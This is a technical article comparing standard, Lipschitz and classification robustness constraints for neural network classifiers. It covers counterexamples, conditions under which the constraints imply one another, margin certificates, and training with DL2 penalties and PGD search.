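A small δ does not prevent steep slopes either. The function 0.01·sin(100,000x) never moves more than 0.01 from its value at 0, so it satisfies SR(0.1, 0.01), whose output limit is a hundred times tighter than that of SR(0.1, 1). But its slope at 0 is 1000, so it fails LR(0.1, 10). Raising the frequency can make the slope arbitrarily large without changing the height, so no positive δ, however small, guarantees any particular L.

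For this reason, the Lipschitz constant cannot be determined from the output range in a region. The sine function covers the range from −0.01 to 0.01 over the ball at every high frequency, but its constant grows with the frequency without limit. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* instead derives a range from the constant, by taking the output at a point plus or minus the constant times a distance.

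For the sine function, the survey's all-pairs constant is 1000 wherever the ball lies, but the smallest L that satisfies LR depends on the ball's centre. If the centre is at the top of a wave, where the slope is 0, the smallest L is about 725, the largest ratio of output change to input change measured from that point.

A deep ReLU network can oscillate like this without large weights. The function 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at t = 1. Each further application to its own output doubles the number of peaks and the slope. One such network computes 10|x|, which runs from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge of the ball of radius 0.1, then applies the function 14 times and multiplies the result by 0.01.

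The output now has 8,192 peaks on each side of the centre and never exceeds 0.01, so it satisfies SR(0.1, 0.01). Its slope at the centre is 0.1 × 2¹⁴, or about 1,638. The network needs 15 hidden layers of two units each, and no weight is larger than 10. Capping individual weights therefore does not give a useful bound on L unless the network's depth and width are also limited.

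## When the reverse implication does hold

Under SR(ε, δ), the Lipschitz inequality in LR(ε, L) can fail only at distances below δ/L from the centre. For example, SR(0.1, 1) implies the inequality for L = 20 at every distance from 0.05 to 0.1. A network that satisfies both SR(0.1, 1) and LR(0.05, 20) therefore satisfies LR(0.1, 20).

With many inputs, the remaining inner ball is a tiny part of the whole ball. For 784 pixels and the L∞ norm, the ball of radius 0.05 has 0.5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of the volume of the ball of radius 0.1. Even for L = 11, where violations can lie up to about 0.09 from the centre, the share is only about 3.5 × 10⁻³³. Random perturbations would almost never land there, so a network that satisfies SR(0.1, 1) would pass a random test of LR(0.1, 11) however steep it is at the centre.

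Getting LR in the inner ball as well takes an assumption about the shape of f.

### Linear and convex functions

The simplest case is a linear map plus a constant, f(x) = Wx + b. Along any ray from the centre x̂, the output changes in proportion to the distance from x̂. Let x lie at distance d from x̂, and let z be the point where the same ray meets the edge of the ε-ball. The change at x is d/ε times the change at z, which SR limits to δ, so ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ (δ/ε) · d. Such a map therefore satisfies LR(ε, δ/ε) whenever it satisfies SR(ε, δ), for any norms and any number of outputs.

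When f(x₁) − f(x₂) depends only on x₁ − x₂, standard robustness at one centre implies the Lipschitz condition everywhere. For the toy classifier, SR(0.1, 1) at one centre implies that L = 10 is valid for all pairs of inputs.

The proof for convex functions is slightly longer. A function with one output is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between any two of its points. Suppose f is convex on the ball and satisfies SR(ε, δ). Let x lie at distance d from the centre, and write t = d/ε. Let z₊ be the edge point on the ray from the centre through x, and let z₋ be the edge point directly opposite.

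1. The point x lies a fraction t of the way from x̂ to z₊. By convexity, f(x) − f(x̂) ≤ t · (f(z₊) − f(x̂)) ≤ tδ.
2. The centre lies between z₋ and x. By convexity, f(x̂) ≤ (f(x) + t · f(z₋))/(1 + t), which rearranges to f(x̂) − f(x) ≤ t · (f(z₋) − f(x̂)) ≤ tδ.

Since tδ = (δ/ε) · d, LR(ε, δ/ε) holds. The first step rules out a steep rise from the centre, and the second rules out a steep fall, because a convex function that falls steeply on one side of the centre must be high on the other side, where it would break the SR limit. The same proof covers concave functions when applied to their negation. With several outputs measured in L∞, the proof applies to each output separately.

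A ReLU network has convex outputs if all its weights after the first layer are non-negative. The four-unit ramp does not meet this condition, because the two output weights that make it level off are both −n.

### Functions with bounded curvature

The reverse implication also holds when curvature is limited, but with a larger L. Suppose f has one output and its second derivative along every line in the ball is at most M in absolute value, so its slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then SR(ε, δ) implies LR(ε, δ/ε + Mε). For the proof, let g(t) be the output at distance t from the centre along any line out from it.

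1. At the edge, g(ε) differs from g(0) + ε · g′(0) by at most Mε²/2. SR keeps g(ε) within δ of g(0), so |g′(0)| ≤ δ/ε + Mε/2.
2. At any distance t up to ε, |g(t) − g(0)| ≤ |g′(0)| · t + Mt²/2. By step 1, this is at most (δ/ε + Mε) · t.

With the running numbers, M = 10 gives L = 11 and M = 100 gives L = 20. For strongly curved functions, the formula can give a much larger L than necessary. SR(ε, δ) also implies SR(r, δ) for every smaller r, so the same proof bounds the ratio by δ/r + Mr inside the r-ball, and outside it the ratio is at most δ/r. The best choice is r = √(δ/M), which gives L = 2√(Mδ) if this r is at most ε. The rapid oscillation 0.01·sin(100,000x) has M = 10⁸. The first formula gives an L of about 10 million and the second gives 2,000, while the true value is 1,000.

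No finite M works for a ReLU network with a kink in the ball, because the slope jumps there. Smooth activation functions avoid the jump. The second derivative of softplus, ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, peaks at α/4 (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*). For Swish, z/(1 + e^(−αz)), the peak is α/2. As α grows, both functions approach ReLU and both peaks grow without limit.

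*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that in a two-layer network, the second derivatives with respect to the input depend directly on those of the activation. They also depend on the weights, so a smooth activation makes M finite but not necessarily small. A unit that multiplies its input by w and its output by v contributes vw² times the activation's second derivative. For softplus with α = 20, that derivative peaks at 5, but w = 10 and v = 1 raise the unit's peak contribution to 500, which adds 50 to L at a radius of 0.1.

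Yu and colleagues trained image classifiers with many values of α and found that accuracy under attack was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10. They ran each setting only once. Their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss as the weights change, so the result is not an estimate of M, which describes what happens as the input changes.

### How close trained networks come

Ordinary image classifiers meet none of these three assumptions exactly, though adversarial training seems to bring them closer to linear.

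A ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces, so SR and LR agree if the whole ball lies in one piece. In practice, this is unlikely. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) warn in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that the zero second derivatives of such a network's logits describe only a very small neighbourhood. They instead estimated curvature by comparing gradients at points a finite distance apart.

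The evidence is against convexity. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied the surfaces where two classes have equal logits in networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. At every boundary point they measured, the surface curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, which would be impossible if the difference between the two logits were convex or concave. Single logits could still be convex, but ordinary training does not constrain the weights to be non-negative.

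Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training flattens these surfaces of equal output. This is weaker support for LR than it sounds, because a function can have flat surfaces of equal output and still be steep. A ramp that depends on a single pixel, for example, has flat surfaces whatever its slope.

Measurements of the loss are more relevant. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples and found that the loss had much lower curvature around 100 test images. Their attack results also suggest lower curvature. If the loss were linear across the L∞ ball, a single step along the signs of the gradient would reach the worst point, so more steps would not strengthen the attack. At a radius of 4/255, the network's accuracy before the extra training was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. Afterwards, the figures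 were 61.0% and 56.9%.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) measured how far the loss departs from linearity. Their γ is the largest gap within the ball between the loss and its linear approximation at the centre. The change in loss is therefore at most the change predicted by the gradient plus γ. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, γ was around 10 when adversarial training used one or two search steps, and around 0.1 with four or more. For comparison, a classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.3. They estimated γ by a search, so the true values may be higher.

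A small γ narrows the gap between SR and LR but does not close it. If a one-output function has γ = 0.1 and satisfies SR(0.1, 1), its slope at the centre is at most (1 + 0.1)/0.1 = 11, so its output changes by at most 11d + 0.1 at distance d. That change is within 20d when d is at least about 0.011, whereas SR alone guarantees this only when d is at least 0.05. At smaller distances than 0.011, the output could still change steeply by up to 0.1, because γ does not shrink with distance.

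These results do not automatically apply to the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so a network can have a constant loss across the ball while its logits violate both standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness.

### The gradient at the centre

If f is differentiable at x̂, LR(ε, L) requires its slope there to be at most L in every direction. Computing the gradient at x̂ takes much less work than checking a whole ball. For L∞ perturbations, the steepest slope is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is 6 + 4 = 10 for A's logit in the toy classifier.

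A small gradient at the centre does not guarantee either condition. The function 1000x² has slope 0 at the centre 0 but reaches 10 at the edge of the ball of radius 0.1, so it fails both SR(0.1, 1) and LR(0.1, 10). The ReLU network 100·ReLU(x − 0.02) is constant around the centre but reaches 8 at the edge, so it also fails both.

The gradient at a point doesn't show how fast the slope changes around it. If the slope at the centre is at most G and the curvature within distance ε is at most M, then LR(ε, G + Mε/2) holds. For 1000x² centred at 0 with ε = 0.1, G is 0 and M is 2000, which gives L = 100, the smallest L that works.

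Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues illustrate this with loss curves that have the same value and slope at a data point but different curvatures. Under their quadratic model, if the loss has slope 1 and must rise by 1 before the prediction changes, the distance needed is 1 with no curvature, 0.36 with a curvature of 10, and 0.13 with a curvature of 100. They also warn that small gradients can make a network hard to attack with gradient-based methods while it remains vulnerable to small perturbations.

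In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, for example, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked a normally trained network on 10,000 ImageNet images. A ten-step gradient attack failed on 0.25% of the images, and on those the loss gradient had an average size of 0.030, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. But AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that uses several loss functions, reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%, so the weaker attack had evidently failed because the gradients were small. They were probably small because the loss is nearly flat when the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, even if the logits are steep.

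Yet training with a penalty on the gradient at unperturbed images works surprisingly well. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used this method on a Swin Transformer, which has smooth activations, and compared it with adversarial training at a radius of 4/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Attack radius | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% |
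| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% |

The gap widens with the radius, as expected if the gradient at the centre is less informative farther out. But it stays small, so these networks do not seem to be much steeper just beyond the data points than at them.

With ResNet-50, another image architecture, the penalty gave 30.00% accuracy at 4/255 with the smooth activation GeLU but only 6.82% with ReLU. The ReLU network's accuracy on unperturbed images also collapsed, to 16.94%, so the training itself had failed, and the gap can't simply be blamed on kinks near the data points. The paper's explanation is that gradient descent isn't guaranteed to work on this penalty when the network's gradient jumps.

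### Four conditions in order of strength

Lipschitz continuity everywhere implies Lipschitz continuity within the ball, which implies LR at the centre, which in turn implies SR. The first three conditions use the same L, and SR uses δ = εL.

All four conditions are equivalent for linear maps, but in general none of the implications can be reversed. The table gives counterexamples for ε = 0.1, L = 10 and the centre 0. Each function satisfies the condition in its row but violates the one in the row above, and those in the last column violate it for every L.

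| Condition | What it compares | ReLU network | Function that fails for every L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz everywhere | Any two inputs | | |
| Lipschitz in the ball | Any two inputs in the ball | 1000·ReLU(x − 0.1) | x² |
| LR(0.1, 10) | The centre and any input in the ball | Sawtooth | x on rationals, 0 elsewhere |
| SR(0.1, 1) | The same, with a fixed limit | Ramp, n = 1000 | √(10\|x\|) |

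The sawtooth is 0 up to x = 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.1 it has 50 teeth, each rising from 0 to 0.5 and falling back to 0 within a width of 0.001. LR(0.1, 10) allows a change of at least 0.5 everywhere in that range, so the network satisfies it. But the sides of the teeth have a slope of 1,000, so the Lipschitz constant on the ball is 1,000. The network needs one ReLU unit for each of the 100 sloping pieces, which is as many hidden units as Casadio and colleagues' classifiers had. More units allow narrower teeth, which can make the constant as large as one likes while LR(0.1, 10) still holds.

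Any single sawtooth has a finite Lipschitz constant. Wurm's function, described earlier, has none, although it satisfies LR at 0. Every interval contains a rational and an irrational number that are arbitrarily close together. Near x = 0.05, the outputs for such a pair differ by about 0.05, so the ratio of output distance to input distance is unbounded.

For a convex function, SR implies LR, but LR still does not imply the all-pairs condition with the same constant. For example, a function that is 0 up to a distance of 0.099 from the centre, then rises linearly to 1 at 0.1, is convex on the ball. It satisfies LR(0.1, 10), but its slope near the edge is 1,000.

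### Requiring the condition at every point

The sawtooth satisfies LR because the condition is applied at only one centre. Wurm notes that LR at every input is equivalent to ordinary Lipschitz continuity. The proof places points along the straight segment between two inputs at distance D, with neighbouring points no more than ε apart. By LR, the output changes over each step by at most L times the length of the step. The lengths add up to D, so the two outputs are at most LD apart. This bound does not depend on ε, so LR(0.001, 10) at every point is as strong as LR(0.1, 10) at every point.

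The same argument gives less for SR. Suppose SR(ε, δ) holds at every point of a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Two inputs at distance D can be joined by at most D/ε + 1 steps of length ε or less, and each step changes the output by at most δ. Therefore

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ (δ/ε) · |x₁ − x₂| + δ.

With the running numbers, the bound is 10D + 1. At a distance of 5, it is 51, only 2% above the Lipschitz bound for L = 10. At a distance of 0.001, it is 1.01, while the Lipschitz bound is 0.01 and SR alone already gives 1. Global SR therefore limits steepness over long distances but not over short ones.

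The extra δ is necessary. A staircase that jumps up by 1 at every multiple of 0.1 satisfies SR(0.1, 1) at every point, because two inputs at most 0.1 apart are never more than one stair apart. But an input just below one jump and an input at the next are barely more than 0.1 apart, and their outputs differ by 2, almost exactly the bound. LR fails at each jump for every L. Replacing the jumps with steep ramps gives continuous staircases with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants.

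### Why data points are not enough

Chaining needs SR at every intermediate point, because each step starts from a new centre, but in practice researchers require robustness only around data points. Casadio and colleagues reported the share of data points at which a constraint holds, and Kessler and colleagues checked their property at each training point because of limitations in the verifier Marabou.

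Suppose there are only two data points, 0 and 1, and f is 0 up to x = 0.4, climbs to 1,000 at x = 0.6 and stays there. The function is constant in the ball of radius 0.1 around each data point, so it satisfies SR(0.1, 1) at both. If SR held at every point in between, chaining would limit the difference between f(0) and f(1) to 11, but the difference is 1,000. Requiring LR at the data points would not limit the difference either, since the function already satisfies LR there, even with L = 0.

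Chaining through the data alone works only where the balls overlap. If two images are at most 2ε apart, the balls around them share a point whose output is within δ of both centres' outputs, so those outputs are within 2δ of each other. At a radius of 0.1 in L∞, the images must differ by at most 0.2 in every pixel. A single pixel that is black in one image and white in the other keeps the balls apart. Covering all possible 784-pixel images would take 5⁷⁸⁴ balls of this radius, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

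## What each constraint says about the predicted class

Standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness limit how much a network's scores change, but most users of a classifier act on the class with the highest score. Neither constraint alone guarantees that this class stays the same. The toy classifier's prediction changed inside a ball where it satisfied both constraints.

### Small changes that flip the class

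Casadio and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with two handwritten 7s. Their hypothetical network gives the class 7 a probability of 85% for the first image and 51% for the second, and they consider two perturbations of each. The table assumes that the class 9 gets all the remaining probability and that every perturbation has size 0.1. SR(0.1, 0.1) then limits the change in each probability to 10 percentage points. LR(0.1, 1) gives the same results because the two limits are equal for perturbations of this size.

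| Probability of 7 | Largest change | SR(0.1, 0.1) | CR(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | 0.02 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 85% to 45% | 0.40 | Violated | Violated |
| 51% to 91% | 0.40 | Violated | Allowed |
| 51% to 49% | 0.02 | Allowed | Violated |

Casadio and colleagues regard CR's results for the uncertain image as mistakes. In their view, a little noise should not raise the network's confidence by 40 points, and a fall of two points is hardly a change. Whether they are right seems to depend on how people use the output. If a machine sorts letters by the predicted digit, the flip to 9 sends a letter to the wrong place, and the jump to 91% does no harm. If a person reviews every prediction below 60%, the jump matters because the image no longer reaches the reviewer.

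The further conclusion that SR and CR agree on confident images is only half true, because an image can satisfy CR and still violate SR. For example, a fall from 85% to 60% keeps the class but violates SR(0.1, 0.1). SR more reliably ensures CR, provided δ is small enough. For 9 to overtake 7 in the first image, the probability of 7 has to fall by more than 0.35, so SR with any smaller δ rules out a flip. For the second image, δ would have to be below 0.01.

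The same paper defines strong classification robustness, which requires the probability of the correct class to be at least a threshold η throughout the ball. If η is above 0.5, this implies CR, because no other class can have a higher probability. SR implies strong classification robustness when the probability of the correct class at the centre is at least η + δ. With the paper's threshold of 0.52, the second image fails strong classification robustness even without a perturbation.

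Although SR and CR do not imply each other, a program that checks CR can also check SR. Wurm proves that an SR question in L∞ can be converted quickly into a CR question about a modified network. One way is to build a classifier with a class whose score is always δ. Each output fᵢ of the original network adds two more classes, with scores fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̂) and fᵢ(x̂) − fᵢ(x). The constant class has the highest score throughout the ball exactly when every output there differs from its value at x̂ by less than δ.

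### What a margin adds

Let c be the class with the highest logit at the centre, and let m be its margin. Suppose a perturbation changes each logit by at most s, so the output moves by at most s in L∞.

1. The logit of c falls by at most s.
2. Every other logit rises by at most s.
3. The lead of c over any other class is therefore at least m − 2s, so c stays on top if m > 2s.

Under SR(ε, δ), s is δ everywhere in the ball, so the class cannot change if m exceeds 2δ. Under LR(ε, L), s is L times the distance, so the class cannot change at any distance up to ε that is also below m/(2L). The table applies both results to the running numbers.

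| Margin at the centre | Protected under SR(0.1, 1) | Protected under LR(0.1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Nothing | Distances below 0.015 |
| 1 | Nothing | Distances below 0.05 |
| 1.9 | Nothing | Distances below 0.095 |
| 3 | The whole ball | The whole ball |

With a margin of 1, SR gives no protection because it allows steep changes next to the centre. Suppose the top logit falls by min(1, 1000d) at distance d while the second rises by the same amount. This satisfies SR(0.1, 1), but the class flips just beyond a distance of 0.0005, and a steeper change would flip it even closer to the centre. Under LR(0.1, 10), the gap between the two logits can shrink by at most 20d, so they cannot meet at a distance below 0.05.

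With a margin of 3, m/(2L) is 0.15, but LR(0.1, 10) limits the output only within a distance of 0.1 from the input. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore take the smaller of the radius derived from the margin and the radius within which the Lipschitz constant is valid.

SR and LR can require very different margins when their constants do not match. Casadio and colleagues used a δ of 10 for SR, and an L of 10 with a radius of 0.1 for LR. With these values, SR guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only if the margin exceeds 20, while LR requires a margin above 2.

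If we measure outputs in L2, the factor of 2 becomes √2. An output change of size s reduces one logit's lead over another by at most √2·s, which happens when the first falls by s/√2 and the second rises by s/√2. SR guarantees that the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball if m > √2·δ, and LR guarantees this for distances below m/(√2·L), up to ε. With δ = 1 and L = 10 in L2, the SR guarantee requires a margin above 1.41, and the LR guarantee has a radius of 0.071 when the margin is 1.

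Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this L2 result for Lipschitz constants over all pairs of inputs, though the argument only needs pairs that include the centre. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general factor for the p-norm, 2^(1−1/p), which is 1 for L1, √2 for L2 and 2 for L∞. They use the same norm for inputs and outputs, but the factor depends only on the output norm. The radius is measured in the input norm, so an L2 radius of 0.071 covers far fewer images than an L∞ radius of the same size.

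A radius obtained this way is called a certificate. It guarantees that the network's prediction stays the same within that radius, even if the prediction is wrong, so CR follows only if the network classifies the centre correctly. Brau and colleagues therefore count a test image towards "certified robust accuracy" only if the prediction is correct and the certificate covers the chosen radius.

Large certificates do not make a classifier accurate either. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) proved that, among two-class classifiers with Lipschitz constant 1, the one with the largest average certificate can misclassify nearly half the data even when the two classes do not overlap. This average counts certificates for wrong predictions as negative.

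### Certificates from pairs of classes

The radius m/(2L) is often smaller than necessary. For the toy classifier, m = 0.3 and L = 10 give a radius of 0.015. Using separate bounds of 10 for A's logit and 5 for B's gives 0.3/15 = 0.02. Bounding the difference between the logits gives the radius of about 0.027 found earlier, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

The separate bounds lose accuracy because no single perturbation is the worst for both logits. A's logit falls fastest when x₁ decreases and x₂ increases, while B's rises fastest when both increase.

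The differences between logits also stay the same when all logits change by the same amount. Adding 1000x₁ to both logits of the toy classifier makes it violate SR(0.1, 1) and LR(0.1, 10), but leaves every prediction and the radius of 0.027 unchanged. A violation of either constraint therefore does not show that the class is easy to change.

Weng and colleagues base their certificate on such differences. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reports a large gain from estimating them directly. At a perturbation size of 1.58, a naive calculation certified barely 1% of handwritten-digit test images, while the paper's method certified a significant share. Some of that gain may come from its tighter estimates of Lipschitz constants.

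A loose estimate of L can shrink the certified radius much more than the margin argument does. For a network trained without any robustness method, Tsuzuku and colleagues' upper bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Using the steepest slope near each data point instead enlarged the radius by only another factor of 1.13. That radius was still 1.82 times smaller than the smallest successful perturbation they found. The original certified radius was therefore about 82 times smaller than that perturbation, mostly because the bound on L was loose.

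### Dividing every score by 100

Dividing all the logits by 100 leaves their order unchanged, so the predicted class doesn't change for any input. Output distances shrink by a factor of 100, so a network that satisfied SR(0.1, 1) and LR(0.1, 10) now satisfies SR(0.1, 0.01) and LR(0.1, 0.1), even though the same perturbations still change its predicted class. A margin m of 3 becomes 0.03, but m/(2L) is still 0.15 because L shrinks by the same factor.

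Dividing the weights and biases of a ReLU network's last layer by a large enough number will therefore make it pass SR(0.1, 1) or LR(0.1, 10). For the same reason, a smaller L does not by itself mean a more robust classifier. The radius from the margin is 0.15 when L = 10 and the margin is 3, but 0.05 when L = 1 and the margin is 0.1. Comparing how often two networks satisfy the same SR or LR constraint is informative only if their scores are on a similar scale. CR does not have this problem because it depends only on which score is highest.

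Béthune and colleagues argue that networks with L = 1 can classify as well as ordinary networks. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with L = 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. They also trained a network with L = 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only have memorised. Limiting L restricts how steeply the scores can change, but not how complicated the decision boundary can be.

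The scale does affect probabilities and training. In a two-class network, a margin of 3 gives the top class a probability of 95%, while a margin of 0.03 gives it 51%. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, penalises low probabilities for the correct class, so minimising it tends to increase margins, which a limit on L restricts.

Béthune and colleagues adjust this balance with a temperature, a number that multiplies the scores before the loss is computed. Raising the temperature has the same effect on the loss as allowing a larger L. They partly blame the default temperature of 1 for the low accuracy others had reported for networks with L = 1. A value such as L = 10 therefore affects training in practice, but how strict it is depends on the loss.

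### Can anyone interpret L?

Casadio and colleagues rank CR as the easiest constraint to interpret, because ε is its only parameter, and LR as the hardest. They object that L relates two different kinds of distance. They argue that people can make sense of a distance between images and a distance between output probabilities, but usually not of the ratio between them. For example, it is hard to say what it means for the probabilities to move by at most twice the distance between two images.

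Dividing a margin m by 2L gives a distance between inputs, which is easier to interpret than L alone. For images in L∞, L is measured in logits per unit of pixel brightness, so m/(2L) is an amount of brightness. With m = 1 and L = 10, it is 0.05, or 12.75 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the prediction cannot change if no pixel changes by more than 12 grey levels.

To train networks for large margins, Tsuzuku and colleagues instead have the user choose a radius c, and the training procedure then aims for margins of at least √2·cL. They describe c as easy to interpret, and the user does not have to choose a value for L.

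The same conversion works for inputs other than images. Luo and colleagues describe text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant based on edit distance, the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. If the difference between two scores changes by at most 1 per edit, two edits cannot change a prediction that has a margin of 2.5.

No similar conversion exists for δ. Together with a margin, it only determines whether SR guarantees that the predicted class stays the same throughout a ball of a radius chosen in advance. For probabilities, δ = 0.1 is easy to interpret as ten percentage points, and the ranking by Casadio and colleagues seems fair. For logits, δ = 1 is hard to interpret without the margins, and L is more informative when the margins are known.

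This reply to the objection requires a margin, so it does not help with networks that output a quantity instead of a class. For these networks, L may be meaningful by itself. For example, if a controller converts a position error into a steering angle, L could be in degrees per metre.

### Images near a true boundary

Requiring a constant class is wrong when the true boundary between two classes passes through the ball, which is why Katz and colleagues preferred to limit the scores. For example, if people read a digit as a 7 about as often as a 9, a perturbation of size 0.1 might make it look clearly like a 9. SR and LR let the prediction change in such cases as long as the scores change gradually.

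CR can be impossible to satisfy. If two images with different labels are at most 0.2 apart in L∞, their balls of radius 0.1 share an input, and CR(0.1) requires that input to have two classes. A classifier that keeps every input's class the same throughout the ball around it must also give all inputs the same class, because a chain of steps shorter than the radius connects any two inputs.

Casadio and colleagues think that data points usually lie away from true boundaries, because most datasets give each image a single label. This is weak evidence, since an ambiguous digit may also have a single label. Béthune and colleagues cite better evidence, from studies that found the classes of common image datasets to be separable. Direct contradictions between nearby images are therefore probably rare at small radii. But a true boundary can still pass close to an image even if no nearby image in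 the dataset has a different label.

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification robustness (CR) and its strong version because of possible inconsistencies. That seems too broad when users act on the predicted class and most images are clear. In that case, CR could be required only for images that people classify with confidence.

Margin certificates avoid the contradiction because their radii shrink near a boundary. Suppose a network satisfies LR(ε, L) at two images that are a distance D apart, with D at most ε, and correctly classifies one as a 7 with margin m₁ and the other as a 9 with margin m₂. Between the two images, the lead of 7 over 9 falls by at least m₁ + m₂. LR limits this fall to 2LD in L∞, so

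m₁/(2L) + m₂/(2L) ≤ D.

The two certified radii therefore add up to at most the distance between the images. If the images are 0.1 apart, the radii cannot both exceed 0.05, whatever L is.

A user who demands larger radii than this must give up correct predictions for some images. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that if the required radius is extremely large, the best solution for their training method is a constant function, which never changes its prediction because it ignores the input.

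## Training with a penalty for violations

Neural networks rarely satisfy SR or LR unless their training takes the constraint into account. The most direct way to do this is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the violation. For each training image, one step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the output at the centre and the ordinary loss there, usually cross-entropy.
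2. Search the ε-ball for an input whose output breaks the constraint.
3. Measure the violation at that input, multiply it by a chosen loss weight and add the result to the ordinary loss.
4. Adjust the network slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random input in the ball and computes the gradient of a chosen quantity, such as the output's distance from f(x̂). It then moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases this quantity, and returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest end of that range. After a set number of rounds, the last input goes into step 3. The start has to be random because the output distance has its minimum, 0, at the centre of the ball, so the gradient there is not useful.

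### From an inequality to a loss

A constraint is either true or false, but training needs a loss that falls gradually as the violation shrinks. A differentiable logic translates constraints into such losses. Casadio and colleagues used DL2, which Marc Fischer and his co-authors introduced in 2019. Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) set out its rules in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*. DL2 translates the inequality a ≤ b into max(a − b, 0) and adds the losses of two conditions joined by "and".

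SR and LR each consist of one inequality that must hold throughout the ball. The search deals with "throughout the ball", and the first rule turns the inequality into a penalty:

- SR penalty: max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ)
- LR penalty: max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − L · |x − x̂|)

If the output moves by 1.4 at a distance of 0.05, the penalty is 0.4 for SR(0.1, 1) and 0.9 for LR(0.1, 10). With matched constants, the LR penalty is always at least as large as the SR penalty, because L · |x − x̂| is at most δ in the ball.

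Two ways of writing the same constraint can give different losses. With L∞ on the outputs, the SR penalty depends only on the logit that changes most. If SR is instead written as ten inequalities joined by "and", one for each logit, DL2 adds up the excesses. If two logits exceed δ by 0.4 and 0.3, the first version gives a loss of 0.4 and the second gives 0.7. Both losses are 0 for the same inputs, but only the second has a gradient that acts to reduce both changes at once.

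Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that DL2's loss corresponds to the truth of the constraint only when it is exactly 0, which they say never happens in training. This objection seems weak for a single inequality. The SR penalty is exactly 0 at any input where the output moves by at most δ, and a penalty of 0.01 means that the output moved 0.01 further than δ. The bigger problem is that the network may violate the constraint at inputs the search never visits.

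### One step on the toy classifier

The toy classifier satisfies SR(0.1, 1), which would make the penalty zero, so this example uses SR(0.1, 0.5). At the centre (0.6, 0.3), the classifier gives class A a probability of 57%, so the cross-entropy is 0.55 if A is correct. Suppose the search ends at (0.5, 0.4), where A's logit has moved by 1.0. This exceeds the limit of 0.5 by 0.5, which is the penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the value Casadio and colleagues used, the total loss is 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.65.

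Lowering the 6 in A's logit, 6x₁ − 4x₂, would reduce the violation, but raising it would make the correct prediction more confident. The gradient with respect to the 6 is −0.255 for the cross-entropy and 0.02 for the weighted penalty, so the step raises the 6. It also raises the −4, but by less, so the violation gets slightly worse. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident, so the penalty's gradient may become the larger of the two later in training.

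The search can also fail, even on this linear classifier. Starting from (0.65, 0.38), where B's logit has moved more than A's, PGD keeps increasing B's logit until it reaches the corner (0.7, 0.4). The output at that corner has moved by only 0.5, so the penalty is 0. Repeating the search from several random starts makes this less likely. In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 30 restarts of 20 rounds each for handwritten digits.

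### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training uses the same kind of search but looks for the input with the highest cross-entropy. Flinkow and colleagues describe this as finding an input at which SR fails, although the procedure uses neither f(x̂) nor δ.

A low worst-case loss implies SR for the probabilities. If the cross-entropy is at most ℓ throughout the ball, the correct class has probability at least e^(−ℓ) at every point in it, including the centre. No class's probability can then differ from its value at the centre by more than 1 − e^(−ℓ). For ℓ = 0.1 this bound is about 0.095, so SR(ε, 0.1) holds.

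Logits have no such guarantee. Suppose a perturbation raises the correct logit from 10 to 30 and leaves the others at 0. The cross-entropy falls, so adversarial training does not penalize the change, although the output has moved by 20. Satisfying SR does not guarantee a low adversarial loss either. A network whose output is constant throughout the ball, with 99% probability on a wrong class, satisfies SR for every δ, but its adversarial loss is at least 4.6.

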